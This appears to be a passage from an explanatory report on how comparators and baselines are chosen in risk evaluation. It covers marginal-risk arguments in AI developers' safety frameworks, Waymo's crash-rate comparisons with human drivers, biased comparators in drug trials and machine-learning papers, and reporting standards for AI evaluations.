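Google considers other public models when it judges the risk of misuse. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. But Google doesn't include other models in its list of considerations when it judges safeguards for models that can automate AI research. This difference makes sense because a criminal can use another company's chatbot instead of Google's, while a rival's unsafe research system doesn't make Google's own system safer.

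Meta's 2025 framework used an extreme form of the competitor baseline. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model. Suppose two companies have models that could each guide an attacker through the same attack. The attack would still be possible if either model were removed, so under a strict reading neither model is critical. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the version that replaced this test in April. Under the new wording, both models could count as critical because two models can both "substantially contribute" to the same attack.

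### The case for measuring added risk

Nobody has a reliable way to measure the absolute risk of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues, who are critical of comparisons with rivals, accept that marginal risk is generally easier to measure and often appropriate. Catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little data. Comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are unknown, as a simple breakdown of the yearly harm from one kind of attack shows:

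expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack, or how many would die if one succeeded. But if a new model changes only the chance of success, these unknowns cancel when an evaluator divides the harm after its release by the harm before. That leaves the ratio of the two chances of success, which a trial can estimate. This ratio has the limits described earlier. The unknowns don't cancel if the model also leads more people to try.

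*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Measuring the error rate of either the AI or the existing process requires the correct answers, which may arrive years later, cost too much to collect or be unknowable. An organisation can sometimes compare the two without knowing the correct answers. If the AI and the existing process give the same answer in 95 cases out of 100, the AI can be wrong in at most five more cases than the existing process.

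The other main argument is that withholding a capability that is already available elsewhere may protect no one. In the invented example above, an attacker has an 11.5% chance of success with the competing model and 12% with the new one. If the competing model is free to download and has no safeguards, perfect safeguards on the new model would lower the attacker's chances by only half a percentage point. They might also turn away biologists with legitimate questions.

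Safeguards cost money too. Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs uses about 20% extra computing power. If a safeguard barely reduces the total risk, a company could do more good by spending the same money on something else, such as detecting outbreaks early.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the rivals that would take its place, and every company has an incentive to believe that about itself.

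An old baseline also stops being informative once every leading model exceeds it. If all of them give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, every new release will exceed the risk threshold when compared with those tools. That result can justify strong safeguards on all of them, but it doesn't distinguish a minor update from a model that would make attacks much easier. To distinguish them, the developer needs a baseline that includes today's models.

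### Twenty small steps

The trouble with a baseline that includes today's models is that it moves. Suppose each release is 5% riskier than the one before, and the developer compares it only with what is already on the market. After n releases, the risk is

1.05ⁿ × the original risk

Suppose each release raises the annual chance of a disaster by 5% relative to the release before it. A chance that starts at 1% would reach 2.65% after 20 releases, though no single release would add more than about 0.13 percentage points. If twenty developers each propose one of those releases, they may never have to defend the total increase, as a single developer who proposed it all at once would.

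A fixed baseline would reveal the rise. If developers had agreed to keep risk no more than 50% above its original level, the ninth release would have broken the limit, because nine increases of 5% compound to about 55%. Alaga and Chen warn of the same pattern, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "risk creep".

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between releases, but software companies fix vulnerabilities and governments can improve their defences against disease. If such measures cut the risk by 5% after each release, they would almost cancel the increase (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), and after 20 releases the risk would be about 5% lower than at the start. Whether small increases add up to a large one therefore depends on how quickly defences improve, which a comparison between two models can't show.

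Google's rule for repeating its assessments avoids one form of the problem by comparing a new version of a model with the last version that was fully assessed, even if several versions came in between. Ten small improvements then count as one large one. The same principle could work across the industry if developers measured the total change since an agreed date as well as the change since last month.

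### Three developers who could each cause the disaster

Marginal risk can also mislead when the baseline stays fixed. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The earlier formula for repeated attacks, with each developer counted as one try, gives a 96% chance of at least one disaster with two developers and 99.2% with three. Each developer can therefore correctly say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 3.2 percentage points. But if all three go ahead for that reason, disaster is almost certain, while the risk from them would be zero if they all stopped.

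The three marginal figures add up to 9.6 points, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the risk belongs to no one, because each developer treats the danger from the other two as part of the background. The size of the gap depends on how likely each developer is to cause the disaster:

| Each developer's chance | Total for three | What each adds to the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.98 points |
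| 20% | 48.8% | 12.8 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

When each developer's chance of causing a disaster is small, its marginal risk is almost the same as the risk it would pose alone, so it can't use its rivals as an excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of losing control over an AI system. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing this, a second such model could double the probability. But if several developers each have an 80% chance, each adds less to the total than if they each had a 20% chance, even though each is four times as dangerous. A limit on marginal risk alone would therefore restrain developers least when the total danger was greatest.

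Real developers use similar methods, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. If the three systems would either all fail for the same reason or all be safe, the total risk would be 80%, and each developer would add nothing to the risk from the other two. Correlation lowers the total here but makes the marginal figures even more misleading.

If the other two developers will go ahead whatever happens, 3.2 points is the most that any one of the three can prevent by stopping, so these calculations don't show that any of them has made a mistake. But that assumption may not hold. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for one company acting alone, but three companies might reach an agreement, and a government with authority over all of them could stop all three. For that government,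 the relevant baseline is a world in which none of them goes ahead, and the figure is 99.2 points.

A company's choice of baseline can also influence what its rivals do. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. They warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If two companies each expect the other to release a dangerous model within six months, both can treat the danger as already present. Their predictions can then lead both to release dangerous models, which neither had planned to do.

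### When a rival's model doesn't cancel the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reasoned that their safeguards achieve less once a similarly capable model is available without safeguards. Williams and colleagues argue that this is true only under certain conditions, and that some of these conditions are often not met.

Using what rival models already do as the baseline fails most clearly when harm from a model's ordinary behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice or encouraging a user's delusions, grows with the number of users. Suppose an unprotected model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A rival with 10 million users and no protections would cause 100 cases a year. If a company with 50 million users removed its own protections because the rival had none, it would cause another 500 a year. The dangerous behaviour was already available from the rival, but these 500 cases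 would be new because the company's users were not using the rival's product.

For deliberate misuse, a rival's model is a suitable baseline only if the attacker knows about it and can switch to it. Williams and colleagues question whether either condition holds. An attacker may use a famous chatbot without knowing that a more obscure one would be more helpful, and running an open model can take hardware and skill that an ordinary chatbot doesn't require. Weaker safeguards on the famous chatbot would then help someone whom the rival's model had not helped.

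Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attack has two steps that must both succeed. Model X succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time. Model Y's rates are the reverse. Either model alone gives a 9% chance of completing the attack, so a company comparing Y with X would conclude that Y adds no risk. But an attacker who used X for the first step and Y for the second would succeed 81% of the time, so releasing Y actually raises the chance of success by 72 percentage points. Williams and colleagues think a second risky model would probably give bad actors some extra benefit.

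Even if all these conditions hold, the company still has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If it were 80% sure of each judgement, and errors were independent, it would have only about a 51% chance of being right on all three.

Developers find some of these judgements hard even for their own models, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4, described earlier, shows. Outsiders know less. They may overestimate a rival's model because of a flattering press release, or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret for security reasons. Both mistakes would favour weaker protection, and a company under commercial pressure has little incentive to look for them. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that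 it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It presented this lack of knowledge as a reason for shared standards, but it is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI could often "rigorously confirm" what its own clause requires.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an external rating, criticised Microsoft's risk assessment as dependent on other companies' tolerance for risk. Microsoft considers how much help its model adds to currently available tools, including open models, so the same model would look safer if another company released a dangerous open model.

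OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would do little on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could cut its own to 25% and still keep the promise. A second company with the same rule could do the same, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk is a stronger protection, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and a series of small increases could each pass it.

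### Comparators in law and in other industries

Governments have to decide which of these comparisons a developer may rely on. Williams and colleagues find the EU's AI Act ambiguous about comparisons with competitors. The accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, which covers protecting a model from theft, but it is less clear whether the Code permits them for safety.

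It makes sense to treat model theft and safeguards on a public chatbot differently. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, so comparing the model with open ones captures nearly all the risk of theft. Safeguards on a public chatbot are still useful when such an open model exists, because they also protect ordinary users and stop attackers who wouldn't have switched to it.

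Companies' own baselines can become part of how they comply with the law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, and to serve as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. The document contains the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats, and the severe risks it lists include the possibility that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Although the number of deaths is fixed, deciding whether a model materially contributed to them still requires a comparator. If an attacker kills 60 people with a chatbot's help but would have killed 60 with a search engine, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the model's contribution was material.

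Courts have faced a version of the three-developer problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, so its marginal contribution is zero. Some courts would still hold every mine liable for failing to protect the worker. AI developers could face similar claims when several models contribute to the same harm, although Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis. A company that recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards because of a competitor would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

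European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is also a marginal test, but it holds newcomers to a minimum instead of letting a company relax its safety measures, and a bad operator doesn't lower that minimum for everyone else. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

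GAMAB would have stopped the series of 5% increases at the first step. But it suits a new system that replaces an old one, as when a railway changes its signals. AI models often remain in use alongside their competitors. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and developers add 19 more that are exactly as safe. Each new model passes the test, and if the risks are independent, the yearly chance of a disaster rises from 0.1% to about 2%. To prevent that, a regulator would need a limit on the total risk as well as on the risk from each new model.

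## Human crash rates as the comparator for driverless cars

A rule such as GAMAB only works if someone can measure how dangerous the existing system is. Nobody can do that for AI-assisted attacks, but driverless cars have an unusually well-documented human baseline because American police record millions of car crashes a year. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses these records to compare its cars with human drivers, and updates the comparison regularly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

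| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The comparison uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and counts crashes regardless of fault. The 55 in the first row is the difference between the roughly 58 such crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance and the three that Waymo had. Three is a small count, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

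Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which can lower their injury-crash rate because there are fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag-deployment crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

### Building the human crash rate

Crash data are easier to get for Waymo than for human drivers, because federal rules require the company to report its crashes. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), who all worked for Waymo, explain how they estimated human crash rates from police records and government estimates of miles driven.

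Scanlon and colleagues first counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless-car company reports every crash involving one of its cars, so 3.3 is the right comparator. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier studies that used the crash count and so made human drivers look safer than they were.

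Next they matched the vehicles and roads. Leaving out lorries and motorcycles raised the national rate from 3.29 to 3.43 crashed vehicles per million miles, and leaving out motorways raised it to 4.10. Location made a bigger difference. The rate was 3.39 in Los Angeles County, 4.31 in the county around Phoenix and 5.86 in San Francisco. Waymo has since refined the location adjustment. Its new method, described in *Dynamic benchmarks*, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

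The last step was to match the definition of a crash. For most of the period, driverless-car companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. People usually report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds a threshold ($1,000 in California), and often not even then. The US road safety regulator estimates that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. To correct for the unreported injury crashes, Waymo in effect divides the police-reported figure by 0.68.

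The table below compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with different human benchmarks. The national rates are for 2022.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Local, with unreported crashes added (Waymo's choice) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Local, police reports only | About 2.6 | 74% |
| National, with unreported crashes added | 1.76 | 62% |
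| National, police reports only | 1.21 | 45% |

Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every row, but the reduction in the last row is only slightly more than half the reduction in the first. The local benchmarks are clearly better, because Waymo drives in cities where people crash more often. The correction for unreported crashes is also reasonable, but it comes from a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by place.

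Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%. Waymo drove 30% of its miles there, but the city accounts for 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers because its human benchmark is so high (6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles). Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mostly because the human rates differ.

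These choices matter less for the most serious crashes. Even if the true human rate were half of Waymo's benchmark, the 95% reduction would fall only to 90%. Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes in this category, so its benchmark probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

### Minor crashes

For minor crashes, the result can reverse if crashes are defined differently for driverless cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read companies' reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard.

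Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes were police-reportable, as in the whole set, it would have had about 290 crashes of any kind, or 5.8 per million miles. Comparing that figure with the human rate of 4.06 would misleadingly suggest that Waymo crashes over 40% more often than people, because the human rate counts only police-reportable crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives an example of the other incidents the 5.8 would include: a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park.

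The same study found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The human crash data are consistent with this explanation. California doesn't require local police to send damage-only crashes to the state database, and Scanlon and colleagues suspect that many are missing. In their 2022 data, 68% of the crashed cars in San Francisco's police records were in injury crashes, compared with 29% around Phoenix.

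If San Francisco's true share were also 29%, its human crash rate would be about 2.4 times the recorded rate, and the 35% reduction would become roughly 72%. Part of the difference between the cities is probably real, since crashes in a dense city more often involve pedestrians and cyclists. The true reduction in San Francisco is therefore likely between 35% and 72%.

Scanlon and colleagues advise against comparing driverless cars with human drivers on crashes in which a car had to be towed, because a driverless car may need a tow for a damaged sensor alone.

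### Changing the human

Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog SF's headline calls this bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the status quo. That is the right measure for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober taxi drivers.

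A crash rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. If those miles were known, the calculation would be

sober rate = average rate × (1 − impaired share of crashes) / (1 − impaired share of miles)

Suppose impaired drivers drive 2% of the miles and have 20% of the injury crashes. The crash rate for sober drivers would then be 82% of the average for all drivers, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% against all drivers to 78% against sober ones. Excluding impaired drivers would shrink Waymo's reduction substantially only if they accounted for most injury crashes.

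Another criticism, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that comparing Waymo's cars with an average fleet, old cars included, mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly test this claim. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars had fewer claims, but using them as the comparator barely changed the result. Waymo also notes that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, emergency braking alone would prevent about one crash in eight.

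Ride-hailing drivers are arguably the closest human equivalent, since they do the same job on the same streets. The University of Michigan's transportation institute helped build a benchmark from 5.6 million miles of mostly ride-hailing trips in San Francisco. Its *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data cover only police-reported crashes and don't show what kinds of places people drive in. Separately, Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 15.5 crashes per million miles for human Uber drivers in the city and 14.1 for driverless Waymos. The table compares that early Waymo rate with five human benchmarks for San Francisco.

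| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's 14.1 is |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, police reports only | 5.9 | 2.4 times as high |
| All drivers, unreported crashes added from surveys and insurance records | 10.5 | 34% higher |
| Uber drivers | 15.5 | 9% lower |
| All drivers, unreported crashes added from a study of cars fitted with recorders | 17.6 | 20% lower |
| Mostly ride-hailing drivers, recorded by sensors | 64.9 | 78% lower |

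The two ride-hailing benchmarks differ by a factor of four, which can't mainly be due to the drivers' skill. Sensors can pick up small knocks that a driver would never report. Scanlon and colleagues say the sensor study's threshold for counting a crash is unclear, so its rate of 64.9 may include contacts that Waymo wouldn't have to report. The Waymo rate is also uncertain because it comes from only about 14 crashes in about a million miles. For minor crashes, then, the method of counting matters more than who is driving. Waymo says no public data give crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of severities, so this choice doesn't arise for serious crashes.

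### A driver who never looks away

Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a better-than-average human driver. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents the reaction time and evasive action of a sober person who is never tired or distracted.

To test the model, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They then simulated what would have happened if either NIEON or Waymo's software had been driving one of the cars. The Robot Report gives the results:

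| | NIEON | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 62% | 75% |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 84% | 93% |

NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, would have prevented collisions in 10 of the 16 conflicts, so it is a much harder comparator than the average driver. Waymo prevented 12, a lead of only two cases. The injury result is more informative because it also gives credit for slower impacts. With Waymo, 7% of the injury risk remained, compared with 16% for NIEON.

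The test covers only part of good driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes between staying out of a conflict and avoiding a collision once in one, and compares the two drivers only on the second, so a driver gets no credit for slowing down before a blind corner. Waymo also created both the software and the human model, NIEON, and ran the simulation. Nobody drives like NIEON all the time, so there are no real miles from which to calculate its crash rate.

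### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Simulation is attractive partly because fatal crashes are rare. On ordinary US streets in 2022, about 18 cars were in a fatal crash for every billion miles driven, or one every 56 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about five fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but its most serious category includes them, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have more than a one-in-four chance of three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

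If h is the human rate and w the driverless rate, the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

miles = (1.96√h + 0.84√w)² / (h − w)²

For fatal crashes, h is 0.018 per million miles. If driverless cars halved that rate, it would take about 1.45 billion miles to show it. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the distances for several kinds of crash:

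| Kind of crash | Miles needed if the true rate is 50% lower | If it is 90% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 6.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 240 million | 56 million |
| Fatal | 1,451 million | 340 million |

Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would reach 340 million miles around the end of the year, but it would not reach 1,451 million until about 2032. By then the total would combine many versions of the software, and miles driven with the early versions might be weak evidence about the cars then on the road.

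The human fatality rate also varies widely by place and time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that it was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays during the day. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. If robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving on weekend nights, the benchmark understates how dangerous human drivers would be on the same trips.

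### When the company builds the benchmark

Waymo benefits from a high human crash rate, and most of its adjustments raise that rate. It also chooses which crashes to display, and in June 2025 it refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes, leaving minor crashes to the downloadable files (Waymo, 2025). Minor human crashes are the ones most often missing from police records, which is a good reason for the change, but severe crashes are also where Waymo looks best. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, worries that such dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and minor incidents. His concern about unusual failures is reasonable, because an average crash rate can hide rare ones.

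Waymo's main defence is that outsiders can check its work. It publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download its mileage and list of crashes and compare them with a different benchmark. The insurance studies do not use police records, though Waymo collaborated on them.

The IIHS study is more independent because its researchers classified the crashes and calculated the human rates themselves. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two studies cover different periods and handle unreported crashes differently, so the close match is partly luck, but it does make Waymo's benchmark unlikely to have produced the reduction.

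*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. In Waymo's data, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's own. Miscounting the miles would change the figure for every crash type by the same factor, so these shares would stay the same. The mix shows that Waymo's cars crash in different ways from people, but it can't show whether the total has fallen.

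Every estimate of the total depends on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. IIHS says that companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and that Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage. Its researchers counted ten police-reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but without mileage they couldn't say whether that was many or few.

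## Reporting a comparator and checking someone else's

Many companies and researchers choose their own comparators, as Waymo does, but don't publish enough data for outsiders to test them. Reviews of drug trials and of machine learning show how often such comparators are too weak and how they get that way.

### How comparators become weak

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. They masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 trials that a drug company had helped to fund. Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured. It was the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%). If abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug only half the time, a result of 27 or more out of 30 would turn up about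 once in 240,000 such reviews.

Trials of the same two drugs tended to reach opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine. These symptom results support the first two claims in the earlier paper's title but not the third.

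Heres and colleagues found several ways a trial could have disadvantaged the competing drug. Studies from the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while some other trials allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out its most effective dose, 20 mg.

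The choice of patients could also affect the comparison. Risperidone had been in use for over five years when newer drugs were tested against it, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded patients it had already failed to help. If such patients make up 30% of a trial, and the old drug helps none of them but 60% of the others, it will help 42% overall. A new drug that helps 60% of all the patients will look 18 points better, even if the two drugs would work equally well in patients who had tried neither. A test built from questions that an older AI model got wrong puts that model at a disadvantage in the same way.

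Heres and colleagues call most of these biases subtle and stress that they have no proof any of them changed a result. Sponsors may also have funded the trials they expected to win, or left unfavorable results unpublished.

Machine learning researchers have rerun some comparisons with a stronger comparator. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked at papers that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe phenomena such as the flow of air or water. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared their system with a weak one, and another two may have.

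One common mistake was to compare speeds at different levels of accuracy. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. In a two-dimensional problem, doubling the grid spacing leaves a quarter as many points and often allows time steps twice as long, so the solver runs about eight times as fast. Doubling the spacing again makes it about 64 times as fast as the original. McGreivy and Hakim point out that comparing speeds this way can make a solver appear faster than itself. If a machine-learning system is only as accurate as the coarsest version but its developers time it against the finest, they can report a 64-fold speedup that the standard solver could have matched by using the coarser grid.

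The other mistake was to compare against an inefficient standard method when a much faster one was available. This needn't be deliberate, because choosing the right method for an equation takes expertise that a machine-learning team may not have. But only four of the 82 papers in the review reported losing to the standard method, which suggests that researchers seldom publish such results.

McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, and the standard method did better in seven of them. They focused on highly cited papers about fairly simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also found that papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so an unusually large gain is a reason to check the comparator more closely.

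In both fields, a weak comparator made the product look better. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer may instead have an incentive to choose a strong one, because a model looks safer when it adds little to a control group that already does well. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack the time or motivation to do well can set an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look riskier than it is. A reader who knows what the evaluator hopes to show can work out which error to look for.

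### From a claim to a comparator

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by writing down the claim before choosing what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines published in May 2026, proposes a standard wording with a slot for each thing a reader needs to know. The table fills in the slots for Active Site's laboratory trial.

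| Slot | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|
| Population and task | 153 novices attempting three core laboratory tasks |
| AI access | Leading models of mid-2025, as well as the internet |
| Outcome and size of the change | 5.2% completed all three tasks, against 6.6% without AI (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Counterfactual | The internet without AI |
| Period | Eight weeks |
| Limits | Trained people, newer models and other tasks need separate evidence |

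The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, and the comparator stands in for it. A claim that doesn't fit the form usually goes beyond its evidence. For example, "AI doesn't help novices in the lab" leaves out the models, the counterfactual and the period.

The same approach works for tests without a control group. Suppose a company wants to advertise its model for finding security flaws in software as "better than human testers". Stated in full, the claim might be that the model finds more flaws in business software than a professional tester would find in a week.

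The alternative in this sentence is hiring a tester for a week, so the matching comparator is a group of professional testers who have a week and their usual software, including AI tools if they normally use them. Testing computer science students with a two-hour limit would be cheaper, but it wouldn't support the claim. A company that can only afford to test students should limit its advertised claim to students.

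The company should then choose the comparator before it sees any results. Suppose it tests five groups of people who would each find 50% of the flaws on average, and chance typically moves each group's score by about five points. The lowest of the five scores will average about 44%. If the model also finds 50%, a company that chooses its comparator afterwards can pick the lowest-scoring group and advertise a lead of about six points that is entirely due to luck. A dated plan, published or filed with an outsider, prevents this. The company can still change the plan for a good reason, as Anthropic did with its limit on critical failures, but it should report the result under both versions.

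A second comparator can test whether the first was any good. Here, a free scanning program would do. Suppose the company plants 200 flaws and gets these results:

| | Flaws found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 136 of 200 | 68% |
| Professional testers | 108 of 200 | 54% |
| Free scanner | 100 of 200 | 50% |

The model leads the testers by 14 points, but the testers barely beat a free scanner. They may have had too little time, or the company may have planted the sort of flaw that scanners catch. Either way, beating them is weak evidence that the model is better than skilled people. The same 14-point lead would be much more convincing if the scanner had found only 15%.

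The company should publish all three raw counts, which are the 136 flaws the model found, the 108 the testers found, and the total of 200. From these, a customer can calculate that the model found 26% more flaws than the testers or missed 30% fewer, and that the 95% interval for its 14-point lead is roughly 5 to 23 points. A customer given only the "26% more" figure can't calculate the others.

### What the standards ask for

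Three recent documents turn parts of this procedure into guidance, but none of them guarantees a strong comparator.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests, is the strictest about disclosure. It grades developers' answers to each of its questions about human baselines. A developer who gives only the basics, such as the participants' qualifications, scores and time limit, meets the minimum. Full credit also requires the margin of error, how the developer motivated participants and how long they typically spent on a question. All of this has to appear in the report itself, even if it is already published elsewhere.

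McCaslin and colleagues expect that most good reasons for leaving out a human baseline will be that it was infeasible or would have been uninformative, for example because weaker models already far outscore experts. A danger level agreed by a panel of experts can replace the human baseline. Another model's score can too, but it brings back the problem of shifting baselines.

STREAM also asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. One example it gives is a model raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. That threshold is possible to meet unless the control group scores above 70%, whereas a fivefold increase becomes impossible once the control group scores above 20%.

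However, STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full credit for a baseline of three unmotivated undergraduates by describing them accurately. The description would still be useful, because readers would know to ignore the comparison.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for less in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), its guide for outside evaluators on tests that a computer can grade. The Network, whose earlier name referred to AI safety institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. The guide says evaluators should consider a human or AI baseline, depending on the purpose, and that any baseline should be statistically robust. It describes registering a plan in advance as best practice. It doesn't cover trials with human participants, attacks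 on safeguards or how to interpret results.

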